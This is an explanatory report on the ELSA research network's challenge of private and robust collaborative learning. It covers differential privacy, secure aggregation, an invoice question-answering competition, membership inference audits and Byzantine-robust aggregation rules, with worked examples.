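# Private and robust collaborative learning: the ELSA grand challenge

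## What the ELSA agenda asks for and how success would be judged

In collaborative learning, several parties train machine learning models together while each keeps its own data. It matters most when useful data are spread across organisations that cannot share them. For example, ten hospitals might each hold records for a few hundred patients with the same rare disease. A model trained on all the records would probably perform better than any that one hospital could train alone, but health data are highly sensitive, and moving them into one database raises the risk of a leak and can face regulatory barriers. Companies that process invoices have a similar problem because their documents could show competitors how they do business.

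The common way around this is federated learning, in which one server coordinates the training. A round goes like this:

1. The server sends the current model to the hospitals.
2. Each hospital trains the model a little further on its own records.
3. Each hospital sends back its update. This is either the change in the model's parameters or the gradient, which shows how to shift the parameters to reduce the error.
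4. The server averages the updates, often giving more weight to hospitals with more records, applies the average to the model and starts the next round.

The records never leave the hospitals, but each hospital sends out an update computed from its records, and that update contains information about them. For a linear model with squared error, the gradient from a single patient is that patient's record multiplied by a number, so anyone who sees the gradient knows the record up to scale. Real updates mix many records, which makes them harder to recover, but *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023), from the research network ELSA, notes that many attacks can still infer a lot from the updates and models that participants and the server exchange. The finished model can also leak information. A membership inference attack tries to tell whether a given person was in the training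 data, and if every patient in the data has the same disease, correctly identifying someone as a member reveals their diagnosis.

The server also has to trust the participants, because it cannot see their records and so cannot check that an update came from honest training. This is a serious problem with plain averaging. If ten hospitals count equally and one of them can guess the sum of the other nine updates, it can set the average to any value *v* by sending 10*v* minus that sum. Corrupting a model with false data or false updates is called poisoning. Researchers call a malicious participant Byzantine, meaning that it may send anything and may collude with others.

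### ELSA and its agenda

ELSA, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, ran from September 2022 to August 2026 under Horizon Europe grant 101070617. Mario Fritz of CISPA, a German research centre for information security, coordinated it. The last year was an extension, as reported in *European research network of excellence "ELSA" extended until August 2026* (Engel, 2025). According to CISPA, the network began with 26 institutions and companies, about 7.5 million euros from the EU and another 2.5 million from the United Kingdom and Switzerland.

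ELSA's research agenda, version 1.0, came out on 31 August 2023 and sets three grand challenges. This report covers "Robust Private Collaborative Learning"; the other two concern technical robustness and human oversight. ELSA (2023) credits Antti Honkela as lead author of the underlying report. The original grant description in CORDIS, the EU's project database, gave the challenge a slightly longer name ending in "at scale".

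The 2023 agenda is still the text to judge against, because no updated version seems to have appeared. An April 2026 presentation by ELSA still listed the agenda as due for an update in 2025, and *What is ELSA?*, from the network's local unit ELLIS Freiburg, describes the same three challenges. The next agenda looks set to come from ELSIS, a successor project that the German government funds and Fritz also coordinates. Its first version is due in the project's twelfth month, with yearly updates after that, according to CISPA's job advertisement for the project, *Postdoctoral Researcher in AI-Based Technology Forecasting, Foresight & Trustworthy AI Policy*. The emphasis of the privacy work did shift a little. By February 2024 the team had taken up foundation models (large models pre-trained on broad data) and private synthetic data as additional themes, according to CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting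 for period 1*, but the 2023 text already included both among its further directions.

### Two guarantees, and a wider setting than federated learning

In federated learning, a single entity runs the process, which usually produces one model. The ELSA agenda also covers more equal arrangements, in which the parties may have different goals. A system with one server and one shared model could therefore be private and robust but still address only part of the challenge.

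For privacy, ELSA chose differential privacy (DP) as the formal guarantee. The idea is that the output of training should barely depend on any one unit of data. In the standard definition, a training procedure *M* is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two data sets *D* and *D′* that differ in one unit and any set *S* of possible outputs,

Pr[*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*] ≤ e^ε · Pr[*M*(*D′*) ∈ *S*] + δ.

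Ignoring δ, which is normally tiny, ε = 0.2 means that one patient's presence can make any outcome at most about 1.22 times as likely. At ε = 8, the factor is almost 3,000. A claim of DP therefore means very little unless it states both epsilon and the unit of protection, which may be a single record (record-level privacy) or everything one participant holds (participant-level privacy).

The guarantee for robustness is Byzantine robustness, which means that training should still succeed when some fraction of the participants behave arbitrarily. ELSA calls such participants the strongest possible type of adversary because there is no limit on how far they may alter their contributions.

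### Robustness when data, goals and privacy all get in the way

ELSA holds that Byzantine robustness is relatively easy if the participants' data are identically distributed, everyone works on the same task and privacy is not a concern. For example, if all ten hospitals treat the same mix of patients, honest updates differ only by chance, so the server can discount an update that is far from the others.

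If one of the ten participants is a children's hospital, its honest update will also differ greatly from the others, and a rule that discounts outliers will discard data that the rest lack. Loosening the rule to include the hospital's update lets an attacker's update differ just as much. False updates are also harder to identify when participants want different models, because there is no common target to compare them against. Finally, many robust aggregation rules have to compare individual updates, which secure aggregation hides from the server to protect privacy.

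The open problem is to do without all these assumptions at once. That situation arises naturally in ELSA's robotics use case, where robots in private homes learn from their cameras and share what they learn. The footage is intimate, and it presumably differs from home to home. A malicious party could poison the shared behaviour of these robots, which move around people. The usual way to protect privacy is to add noise during training, but noise can make the robots less accurate, which is also a safety concern. ELSA concludes that developers cannot simply apply privacy tools and robustness tools independently and will need methods that combine the two.

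The same heading in the agenda also covers online multi-agent learning, a more theoretical problem. There is no central server, and each agent in the network communicates only with its neighbours. At every step, an agent predicts the next item in its own data stream, incurs a loss and shares the feedback. Performance is measured by regret, the agent's total loss minus the total loss of the best fixed model in hindsight. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, the average gap shrinks to zero. The single-task version uses the best global model for all the streams as the comparison, while the multi-task version uses the best model for each agent's own stream. ELSA asks for a precise account of how much a given level of DP increases regret, including when agents require different privacy levels.

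Recent work has made progress on parts of this. *Differentially Private Distributed Optimization via the Intrinsic Randomness of Zeroth-Order Estimators* (2026) gets its privacy from the randomness already present when agents estimate gradients from loss values, and it judges an agent's decisions by the losses of the whole network. Its online analysis assumes convex losses, which rules out ordinary neural networks. *Differentially Private Online Distributed Aggregative Games* (2025) adds communication and feedback delays. In its simulations of competing producers at ε = 0.2 and without delays, average losses fell toward zero, which is consistent with regret that grows more slowly than time.

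### Privacy, usefulness and a reason to take part

The second research challenge is to come as close as possible to the accuracy achievable with a trusted central party, without needing one. Secure aggregation is one of the tools for this. If participants trust nobody, each can add noise to its own contribution before sharing it, but ELSA notes that this approach, called local DP, leads to poor utility. If everyone trusts one central party with the raw data, much less noise is needed, but participants must send their data to that party. ELSA also wants work on methods that get protection from sources other than added noise, such as the random choice of training batches, or pruning and rounding the model's parameters, and on combining these methods with DP.

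Participants who dislike the resulting balance can leave, so the agenda also includes finding a way to pay data owners for their loss of privacy, at a price acceptable to both them and whoever wants the model. This requires estimating what each participant contributed. One possible measure is the Shapley value, the average of what a participant adds across all the orders in which the group could have formed. Contributions are hard to estimate in federated learning because accuracy, privacy, fairness and communication all count.

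The clearest recent theorem concerns a related problem, the cost of supplying data. Procaccia, Shao and Shapira (2025), in *Incentives in Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Agents*, showed that when participants act on their own, there may be no stable outcome in pure strategies, and even the best stable outcome can cost arbitrarily more than cooperation. Paying each participant exactly what its samples cost, and using an efficient method to decide who supplies what, removes any reason to manipulate the system. *Privacy as Commodity* (2026) designs an auction in which participants sell privacy in units of epsilon. It aims to make honest bidding the best strategy and leave no one worse off for joining, but it has to approximate the auction's equilibrium, which is very hard to compute for many participants. None of this yet amounts to the general pricing framework that ELSA wanted, and payment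 schemes also create new ways to cheat. *Strategic Incentivization for Locally Differentially Private Federated Learning* (2025), which rewards participants with tokens that they later spend on the updated model, leaves adversarial attacks to future work.

### Communication, further directions and the other use cases

ELSA's third research challenge is efficiency. On most distributed systems, sending information between devices uses far more resources than reading memory and computing locally, and the best balance between communication and local computation depends on the data, the hardware and the training goal. By 2023 researchers had many ways to reduce communication, but ELSA found that these had yet to be combined with privacy, robustness and models that suit each participant.

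The further directions are a mixed list:

- Private synthetic data: artificial records that people could share and analyse as if they were real. Strong DP makes good ones hard to generate, and treating them as real can bias the analysis.
- Verification: ways for an analyst to prove to a data holder that an algorithm is differentially private before it runs on the holder's data.
- DP for data in which several people's contributions are intertwined, so that no single person's part separates cleanly.
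- Public data and pre-trained models. Fine-tuning a large existing model has greatly improved accuracy under DP. There is a catch, which is that the test data may already have been in the pre-training set, and then the results mislead.

The remaining use cases are health and document processing. In health, the consensus model lets researchers analyse lightly modified records inside a secure environment and take out only strongly anonymised results. For studies that need records from many such environments, ELSA proposes federated learning combined with DP. The network's own health use case was federated genome medicine, which the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and NVIDIA led, according to ELLIS Freiburg.

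In the document case, where models answer questions about a page such as an invoice, someone has to decide what one unit of data is, a difficulty that the formal definition of DP hides. Protecting a single invoice is probably too weak because the same provider can appear on many of them, but protecting everything from one provider may make learning very difficult when that provider is huge. ELSA left this open and suggested that applications like this may need new formulations.

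### How to judge a system

Any private learning method can trade some accuracy for more privacy, so each has a curve of possible results rather than a single score. Evaluators can compare two methods by fixing the accuracy and comparing privacy, or the reverse. ELSA favours fixing privacy because it considers legal privacy requirements a hard constraint.

The privacy level needs a mathematical proof because DP must hold for every possible pair of neighbouring data sets, and there are far too many to test. The proof covers only the algorithm on paper, and the code may contain bugs or behave differently because computers round numbers. Privacy auditing looks for such failures by constructing examples that would contradict the claimed guarantee. It can show that an implementation is faulty, but finding no failures does not prove that the implementation is correct.

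The ELSA agenda also calls for testing systems with attacks, because the proof gives only an upper limit on a system's vulnerability, while a successful attack gives a lower limit. The strongest attackers would watch the messages during training, perhaps while taking part themselves, but the volume of data makes this hard to organise. Attacking the finished model is much easier, either with full access to its internals or through a restricted interface. A system that has withstood only attacks on the finished model may still leak information through its training updates.

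All of these rules concern privacy. The chapter has no matching procedure for robustness: it fixes neither the share of malicious participants nor a measure of the damage they do. It names no acceptable epsilon either, so there is no threshold at which a system has officially met the challenge. Someone judging one can still get a long way with these questions, the ones on malicious participants coming from the challenge's own definition of them:

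1. Who coordinates the training, and can participants with different goals each get a model that suits them?
2. What are epsilon, delta and the protected unit? Does the guarantee hold against the server and the other participants, or only against people who see the finished model?
3. Is there a proof of DP, and has anyone audited the code?
4. At that fixed privacy level, how well does the model do its task? Would a participant have done better alone?
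5. What share of participants can be malicious, and may they really send anything?
6. How different can the honest participants' data be before the robustness guarantee becomes useless?
7. Do privacy and robustness hold in the same training run, with the same settings?
8. Who has attacked the system, and did they see the updates or just the final model?
9. How much communication and computation does it take?
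10. What does a data owner get in return for the privacy it gives up?

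## Keeping each participant's data private

### Whom to protect against, and what to protect

Before choosing a method, the designer has to decide who must not learn about the data. With the ten hospitals there are three candidates:

- The server, which receives the updates and is in the best position to reconstruct records from them.
- The other hospitals, which get a new version of the shared model in every round and can compare it with the last one.
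- Anyone who uses the finished model, either through its answers or, if the hospitals publish it, through its parameters.

Cryptography can stop the server from reading individual updates, but a model trained under encryption can still leak its training data to users. Differential privacy (DP) limits that leak, so most systems need both. Capano, Böhler and Weggenmann (2026), in *SoK*, surveyed 22 works that combine the two. They assume by default that every party is "semi-honest", meaning it follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the messages it sees.

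The designer also has to choose the unit of protection. ELSA worries that protecting single invoices is too weak for a provider, the business that issued them, and simple arithmetic supports this concern. If removing one document can change the probability of an outcome by a factor of e^ε, removing *k* documents can change it by e^(kε). In ELSA's own invoice data, the average provider has just under six documents (Tobaben, Souibgui and colleagues, 2024, *NeurIPS 2023 Competition*). At ε = 1 per document, the factor for a provider with six documents is about 400 rather than 2.7, and a provider with a hundred has no meaningful guarantee.

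Protecting all of a provider's data together fixes this, but has the drawback that ELSA pointed out for huge providers. If one provider issued half of the invoices, the model has to come out almost the same with or without them, so it can learn very little that is found only in those invoices.

### Clipping, noise and the privacy budget

The aim is now to satisfy the (ε, δ) inequality from the previous section for the chosen unit. Gradients have no natural upper limit, so one unusual patient could shift the model a long way, and no fixed amount of noise would hide that. Training under DP therefore works like this:

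1. Compute the contribution *g* of each unit.
2. Clip it: if its length ‖*g*‖ is above a threshold *C*, multiply it by *C*/‖*g*‖.
3. Add up the clipped contributions, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate of the sum.

The threshold is awkward to choose. A low one throws away part of the large contributions, and a high one requires more noise.

For a single release with ε below 1, it is enough to set σ = *C* · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε. Suppose that 100 participants each contribute one number, clipped to lie between −1 and 1, and that two data sets count as neighbours if replacing one participant's number with zero turns one into the other. The sum then changes by at most 1. With σ = 5 and δ = 0.00001, the formula gives an ε of about 0.97. (The formula is a convenient upper bound, and an exact calculation gives about 0.73.)

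Training takes many rounds, and each one reveals a little more. The simplest way to measure the total privacy loss is to add up the epsilons, which gives 97 for 100 rounds, or no protection. Better methods give a much lower total. One of them, zero-concentrated DP (zCDP), assigns each release a privacy loss ρ = *C*²/(2σ²), adds up the losses and converts the total ρ into ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)). In the example, ρ is 0.02 per round and 2 over 100 rounds, so the final ε is about 11.6, which is still weak protection. A real system would use more noise or fewer rounds, or would train on a random sample of the data each time. Sampling helps because an attacker who does not know whether someone's data was used in a round learns less from the result.

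### Where to add the noise

If the participants trust the server, it can add the noise after summing. Dividing the sum by 100 to get the average also reduces the noise from 5 to 0.05. The result is accurate, but the server sees everyone's contribution.

Under local DP, each participant must add the full noise of 5 to make their number safe by itself before sending it. A hundred independent noises add up to √100 × 5 = 50, so the average is off by 0.5. This is close to useless for a quantity between −1 and 1, and bringing the error back to 0.05 would require 10,000 participants. In practice, even a large number of participants is not always enough. Capano and colleagues mention a local DP system at Google that failed to detect a common signal among a million users despite billions of reports.

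Participants can match the accuracy of a trusted server without having to trust one if they split the noise between them. Each of the 100 adds noise with a standard deviation of only 0.5. The noise in the sum then has a standard deviation of √100 × 0.5 = 5, so the average is again off by about 0.05. But noise of 0.5 hardly protects one participant's number, so this keeps the data private only if the server sees nothing except the sum.

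### Secure aggregation

Secure aggregation gives the server only the sum of the participants' updates by using masks that cancel. Every pair of participants agrees on a secret random number, which one adds to its update and the other subtracts. Say hospitals A, B and C hold the values 3, 5 and 9, and all arithmetic is modulo 100, so only the last two digits count. A and B agree on 40, A and C on 17, and B and C on 62.

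- A sends 3 + 40 + 17 = 60.
- B sends 5 − 40 + 62 = 27.
- C sends 9 − 17 − 62 = −70, which is 30 modulo 100.

The server adds 60, 27 and 30 and gets 117, or 17 modulo 100, which is 3 + 5 + 9. Each message on its own looks like a random number to the server. Real updates must first be converted to whole numbers. For example, the protocol in *Secure Aggregation for Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning on Clinical EEG Data* (2026) rounds them and works modulo 2³².

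If C drops out after agreeing on its masks, 17 and 62 no longer cancel. The participants therefore give each other shares of their secret keys in advance, and the server collects enough shares from those who remain to work out C's masks and remove them. But C may only be slow, and if its message arrives after the server has worked out its masks, the server could read it. According to *LightSecAgg* (2021), the original protocol deals with this by having every participant add another private mask, which the server recovers only for those who did not drop out. With *N* participants, the protocol tolerates *T* colluding ones and *D* dropouts as long as *N* − *D* > *T*. The server's work grows with the square of *N*, which is a serious bottleneck for large groups.

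When participants drop out, the sum also loses their noise. If 36 of the 100 participants drop out, the noise on the sum falls from 5 to 4, and the true ε is higher than the advertised one, with no visible sign of a problem. *How to DP-fy Your Data* (2025), a practical guide, warns about this failure. Colluding participants can cause it too, since they know their own noise and can subtract it. To guard against both, everyone can add somewhat more noise than their share, which makes the result less accurate.

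A more thorough option is to have servers run the whole training on encrypted data, so nobody sees the intermediate models. Capano and colleagues found that this can be 1,000 times slower than ordinary training.

### ELSA's invoice competition

The main test of these methods to come out of ELSA is PFL-DocVQA, a competition at the NeurIPS 2023 machine learning conference in which models answered questions about invoices. The teams were outside researchers who simulated ten participants, each holding training data from its own set of providers. The data set covers 6,574 providers in all. Every team started from the same pre-trained model with 250 million parameters. The models were scored with ANLS, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives partial credit for slightly misspelled answers.

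Track 1 had no privacy requirement. Teams had to communicate as little as possible while staying within 5% of the score of the organisers' baseline, which used 44.66 GB and scored 0.8873 on the secret test set. Muhamed, Kuo and Smith won with 0.38 GB, over 99% less than the baseline, and a score of 0.8566. They used LoRA, which freezes most of a model and trains small additional matrices, so participants exchanged 3.4 million parameters rather than 250 million. The runners-up changed the optimiser instead and scored 0.8891 with 10.01 GB.

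Muhamed and colleagues went much further, getting down to 7.7 MB with a score of 0.8673 by using one participant per round, training for longer between rounds and rounding each parameter to about 4 bits. But not all of this carries over to private training. They point out that using fewer participants per round makes it harder to limit any one participant's influence, which increases the privacy loss.

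Track 2 required differential privacy at an ε of 1, 4 or 8 with δ = 0.00001, protecting all of a provider's data as a single unit.

| | ε = 1 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' private baseline | 0.4832 | 0.5024 | 0.5132 |
| Winning entry | 0.5854 | 0.6121 | 0.6225 |
| Winner's loss compared with the non-private baseline (0.8873) | 0.3019 | 0.2752 | 0.2648 |

The winners, Ragul N and Kutum, also used LoRA, which reduced communication enough for them to run 30 rounds instead of 5. LoRA also helps under DP, because a clipped update has length at most *C* however many parameters it covers, while the noise has a length of about σ√*d* for *d* parameters. Reducing *d* from 250 million to 3.4 million shortens the noise by a factor of more than eight.

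Weakening the privacy guarantee from ε = 1 to ε = 8 raised the winning score by only 0.037, leaving a gap of about 0.26 to the non-private baseline. The amount of noise is probably not the only cause of that gap. The runners-up traced part of their loss in performance to clipping, because their optimiser, AdamW, often produced long updates and clipping them removed useful information. After the deadline, they switched to a simpler optimiser and scored 0.5918 at ε = 1, better than the winning entry.

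A participant would probably not want the result either. When Muhamed and colleagues trained on a single participant's data, they scored about 0.83 on the validation set. A company that used such a model only internally would need DP much less, and it would have done far better alone than with the best private model.

The competition was also easier than real life because neither track included malicious participants, and only one participant held each provider's invoices. Real providers bill many customers, so someone would have to track the privacy loss across all of them.

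### Checking the claims

Each team in track 2 had to submit a privacy proof and its source code. Several organisers reviewed these separately, focusing on the clipping, the noise and the privacy loss calculation, where small mistakes can void the guarantee. They ran no attacks or automated audits, and they acknowledge that manual review would not scale to a large competition. Reviewers now have more guidance, because NIST, the US standards agency, finalised its *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* in March 2025.

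Attacks provide a number to compare with the claimed ε. For membership inference, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of non-members that the attacker mistakes for members. DP implies that

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ.

An attack that finds 60% of the members at a false positive rate of 1% shows that ε is at least ln 60, or about 4.1, provided there are enough trials to rule out luck. If the developers had claimed ε = 1, either the proof or the code would be wrong.

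The attack has to target the unit being protected. *DocMIA* (2025) describes such an attack, which comes with the invoice data. The attacker holds some of a provider's invoices, none of them used in training, and tries to tell whether the training data included other invoices from that provider.

The 2026 edition of ELSA's Health Privacy Challenge ran at CAMDA, a yearly data analysis conference. Blue teams built generators for synthetic gene expression data, which are artificial records of how active each gene is in a patient or cell. Red teams tried to work out whose data had trained the previous year's generators. A separate track covered data from single cells. The generators train on pooled data, so the challenge tests what a release reveals, but not what participants would reveal by exchanging updates.

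Releasing synthetic data can easily expose who was in the training set. In the single-cell track, Giledereli, Temiz and Sattarzadeh Khanehbargh (2026), in *Benchmarking Recent Single-Cell Synthetic Data Generation Methods on the OneK1K Dataset*, tested a generator that alters the most variable genes, 1,118 out of 25,834, and normally copies the values of all the others unchanged. Because of the copied values, membership inference reached an AUC of 1.0, which means that it separated members from non-members perfectly; guessing gives 0.5. When the team instead drew those values at random around the training averages, the AUC fell to 0.494. The version that copied values had scored better on several measures of biological quality, so someone judging by quality alone might have chosen it.

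An AUC near 0.5 shows only that one particular attack failed, and a better one could succeed. Tucker, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data*, attacked a generator trained on patients with ten types of cancer, using only the synthetic records and a reference group of other patients. A standard attack, after tuning, found 38% of the training patients at a false positive rate of 1%. They then removed the 100 strongest patterns of variation across patients, leaving mostly what was specific to each person, and found 60%. This result comes from a single run against a generator without DP. Removing the strongest patterns did not help on a breast cancer data set that had no separate reference group. The risk of a release thus depends partly on what other data attackers can get, and it can grow after publication. The challenge also supplies a generator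 with DP at ε = 10, but Tucker and colleagues left testing it for future work.

### Pre-trained models and the data behind them

All the invoice entries started from a pre-trained model, which has become the usual way to make DP practical. Fine-tuning needs fewer rounds than training from scratch and can change far fewer parameters, and both reduce the damage from noise. *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025) describes the same approach for Microsoft's SwiftKey keyboard. Its developers pre-trained a model on general data and then fine-tuned it under DP on what users typed, with small but consistent gains over the model in production.

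The guarantee from fine-tuning under DP covers only the fine-tuning data. Text from the public web can contain sensitive personal information, and language models sometimes reproduce their training text word for word. Fine-tuning under DP does not remove anything a model has already memorised. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) argues that calling a model fine-tuned this way private creates a false sense of security.

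An alternative is to train a whole language model under differential privacy (DP), as Google did with VaultGemma. The model has 1 billion parameters and satisfies DP with ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Tests that prompted it with the beginnings of about a million training passages found no memorised continuations, whereas every earlier Gemma model trained without DP had shown some.

VaultGemma performed much worse than the non-private Gemma 3 of the same size. It scored 51.8 on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, compared with 71.3 for Gemma 3, and 11.2 on the trivia test TriviaQA, compared with 39.8. Its developers put it roughly level with non-private models from five years earlier. The gap was smaller in the factual accuracy of longer answers. In *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026), VaultGemma averaged 43.2% on AI topics and Gemma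 3 averaged 51.9%. The two models also differ in training data and design, so DP may not account for the whole gap.

The protected unit is only a sequence of 1,024 tokens (word fragments). A long document spans several units, and a sequence that occurs twice counts as two, so a person whose details appear on many web pages gets much less protection than ε = 2 suggests. Google also trained VaultGemma in one place on data it already held, which avoided the problems of collaborative learning.

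### A deployed federated system

Google's Gboard keyboard is a better example of private collaborative learning at scale. Its older system computed updates on people's phones and used secure aggregation and differential privacy. But some of the best private training algorithms use noise that is correlated from one round to the next, and such noise is hard to distribute among participants with standard secure aggregation, according to *How to DP-fy Your Data*.

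The new system, which Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*, describe, relies on trusted execution environments. These are protected areas of a processor that shield their contents from the machine's operator and can prove to outsiders which program they are running. It works as follows:

1. A phone checks a public log to see which programs may process its data.
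2. It encrypts its training data and uploads them together with that list of programs.
3. A key service, itself in protected hardware, releases the decryption key only to programs on the list.
4. One of these programs trains the model under DP and releases the result.

Outsiders can read the programs and check how they achieve differential privacy. The phones send out their data, though encrypted, so this is federated learning only in a broader sense than usual.

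Collecting all the uploads before training also improves the trade-off between privacy and accuracy, because the server can spread each phone's participation evenly over the rounds instead of depending on which phones happen to be charging and on WiFi. After 5,000 rounds of training an English model, no phone had taken part more than 3 times, compared with up to 8 in the older system. The privacy loss, measured in zCDP, fell from 0.641 for the previous production model to 0.215. By the conversion formula above with δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε fell from about 8.3 to 4.7. The protected unit is one device's data.

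In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the rate at which users corrected suggestions were about the same as with an earlier model. That model also used DP, so the test does not show how much DP reduces accuracy. The models are also small, with at most 10 million parameters so far. Users no longer have to trust whoever runs the servers, but they do have to trust the protected hardware from AMD and Intel, and the current generation of such hardware has known security weaknesses.

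## Learning despite malicious participants

The privacy methods above mostly assume that every participant follows the protocol. Research on Byzantine robustness assumes that up to *f* of the *n* participants may send anything, and that the server does not know which ones. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) assumes that these malicious participants also know the aggregation rule and everyone else's updates. The server is honest and tries to find the model with the lowest average loss on the honest participants' data, since the malicious ones' data could be anything.

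One participant who can guess the other updates can set a plain average to any value. Blanchard and colleagues proved that a single malicious participant can also dictate any weighted sum in which every weight is above zero, so giving participants different weights does not help.

No rule works in general once *f* reaches half of *n*. Suppose five hospitals send 1 and the other five send −1. The right answer is 1 if the first five are honest and −1 if the others are, but the server receives the same ten numbers in both cases. Any answer it gives will be wrong in at least one case, and the error grows with the distance between the two groups.

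### Four robust rules

With fewer attackers, the server can replace the average with a rule that limits the influence of outliers. Take ten hospitals whose updates are single numbers. Seven honest ones send 0.9, 0.95, 1, 1, 1, 1.05 and 1.1. An eighth honest hospital, which has unusual patients, sends 3, and two malicious ones send −10. The server wants the honest mean, 1.25, but the plain mean is −1, which would move the model in the wrong direction. The main robust rules do better:

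- The coordinate-wise median handles each parameter separately and takes the middle value, which here is 1.
- The trimmed mean also handles each parameter separately. It drops the *f* highest and *f* lowest values and averages the rest. With *f* = 2 it drops both −10s, but also 1.1 and 3, and gives 0.98.
- Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed, compares whole updates. It gives each one a score, the sum of the squared distances to its *n* − *f* − 2 nearest neighbours, and uses the single update with the lowest score. Here that is one of the 1s.
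- Centred clipping, from Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, starts from a reference point, normally the previous round's result. It shortens each update's difference from that point to at most τ and then moves the point by the average of the shortened differences. With a reference point of 1 and τ = 1, the unusual hospital pulls the sum up by 1 and each attacker pulls it down by 1, so the result is 0.9.

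Krum compares each update only with its near neighbours because attackers could otherwise work together. One could send an extreme update that drags the overall average away, and another could send that average and be selected. In practice, people often prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the updates with the lowest scores. *Byzantine Machine Learning* (Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues, 2026) gave the first proof that MultiKrum is robust.

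All four rules stop the attack, but the median, the trimmed mean and Krum also lose the unusual hospital's contribution. They would give the same answers if that hospital had sent 300. Centred clipping keeps part of the hospital's influence, but raising τ to 2 doubles both its influence and each attacker's, and the result falls to 0.8.

Some robust aggregation rules can ignore rare data even when nobody is malicious. Karimireddy and colleagues trained models on images of digits in which one class made up half of the data, the next a quarter, and so on. With Krum and two median-based rules, accuracy stayed at about 75%, the combined share of the two most common classes. Trimmed mean and centred clipping did not have this limit. For hospitals, the ignored classes could be the rare diseases they are collaborating to study.

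### Momentum and mixing

Honest updates vary from round to round because participants compute them on small random batches. Attackers can hide in this noise by sending updates that are slightly wrong, always in the same direction. Each update looks normal, but the errors add up over many rounds. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that any method that does not track participants across rounds can be left with an error that remains however long training lasts.

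Momentum deals with this. Instead of its latest gradient *g*, each participant sends a running average *m*, which it updates as

*m* ← β*m* + (1 − β)*g*.

With β = 0.9, this averages roughly the last ten gradients. The noise in honest participants' gradients partly cancels out, so a persistent push in one direction becomes easier to spot. The method relies on the same participants being malicious throughout training. The server therefore has to register participants and prevent one attacker from posing as many.

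Momentum does not solve the problem of the unusual hospital, whose updates differ because its patients do. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) proposed nearest-neighbour mixing for this. Before applying a robust rule, the server replaces each update with the average of its *n* − *f* nearest updates, including itself. In the example, the eight nearest numbers to any honest number are the eight honest ones, so each of those becomes 1.25. The two −10s become about −1.76. The trimmed mean then gives exactly 1.25, which is the average of all eight honest numbers, including the unusual hospital's.

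The benefit also shows in real training. *Fixing by Mixing* tested five attacks on digit recognition. The 17 participants, four of them malicious, held very different data. Without attackers, the model reached 98% accuracy. The table gives the accuracy under whichever attack reduced it most.

| Rule | Alone | With mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 10.2% | 70.1% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 19.5% | 75.2% |
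| Trimmed mean | 27.5% | 79.0% |

These figures are the highest accuracy reached at any point during training, so the final models may have been worse. Even the best combination lost 19 percentage points of accuracy.

A subtler attack also defeats mixing in the hospital example. If the two attackers send −0.5, their values are closer to those of the seven ordinary hospitals than the unusual hospital's 3 is. Mixing then averages a false number into each ordinary update and leaves out the unusual hospital. The result is 0.81, which is worse than what the trimmed mean gives without mixing.

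### An error that no algorithm can remove

Theorists measure a rule by its robustness coefficient κ, the smallest number for which the squared distance between the rule's output and the mean of the honest updates is never more than κ times the variance of those updates. Bareilles and colleagues restate the result that no rule can have a κ below *f*/(*n* − 2*f*).

A small example shows where this comes from. Six hospitals send 1, two send 3 and two send −1, and the server knows that up to two are malicious. The honest mean is 1.5 if the hospitals that sent −1 are malicious, and 0.5 if those that sent 3 are. The server's best answer is 1, which is off by 0.5 in either case. The squared error is 0.25 and the honest variance is 0.75, so the ratio is one third, which equals *f*/(*n* − 2*f*) for *f* = 2 and *n* = 10.

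The same ambiguity limits training. Let *G*² be an upper bound on the variance of the honest participants' gradients, so that *G* measures heterogeneity, or how much their data differ. *Fixing by Mixing* shows that after *T* rounds of training with full gradients, the squared length of the average honest gradient, which would be zero at an optimum, is at most

4κ*G*² + *c*/*T*,

where *c* depends on the loss function and the starting model. More training shrinks only the second term. The first remains, and for any algorithm the guaranteed error has a floor of order (*f*/*n*)*G*². Mixing reaches this order, so later rules can improve only the constants.

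More rounds do not help because malicious participants can act like honest ones with unusual data. They make up a data set and send the updates it would produce, round after round. The server gets more messages but still cannot tell from them whose data are real. Recruiting more participants does not help either if the malicious share stays the same. Ruan, Wang and Liu (2026) confirmed in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* that momentum removes the error caused by random batches but not the error caused by heterogeneity.

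Expecting training to tolerate almost half of the participants being malicious is also optimistic. In many tasks, honest gradients differ more when the average gradient is large, so one fixed *G* does not describe them well. In *Robust Distributed Learning*, Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) therefore allowed the variance to be as large as *G*² + *B*² times the squared length of the average honest gradient. They proved that, under this assumption, no algorithm can give a guarantee unless *f*/*n* is below 1/(2 + *B*²). With *B* = 1, training can fail completely once a third of the participants are malicious.

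Anyone judging a system should therefore ask how much participants' data differed when its developers tested it. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (Xiang, Ioannidis and colleagues, 2026) states that the original analyses of the main robust rules all assumed identically distributed data, the case in which the floor vanishes. The bound also concerns the average over honest participants, so a model can satisfy it and still do badly for one hospital whose data differ from the rest.

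### Do those with most to learn face the most danger?

A participant could compare updates with each other or test what each one does to the model. Raynal and Troncoso (2025) argue in *On the Conflict Between Robustness and Learning in Collaborative Machine Learning* that neither approach can remove the risk of manipulation without preventing learning.

They argue that a participant can reliably test updates only on the kinds of data it holds. A children's hospital can check whether an update makes the model worse for children, but it has no adult patients to test it on. If its records covered every kind of patient, its checks would be reliable, but it could then train a good model alone. The participants with the most to learn from others are therefore the least able to recognise harmful updates. A server that tests updates on its own data has the same problem.

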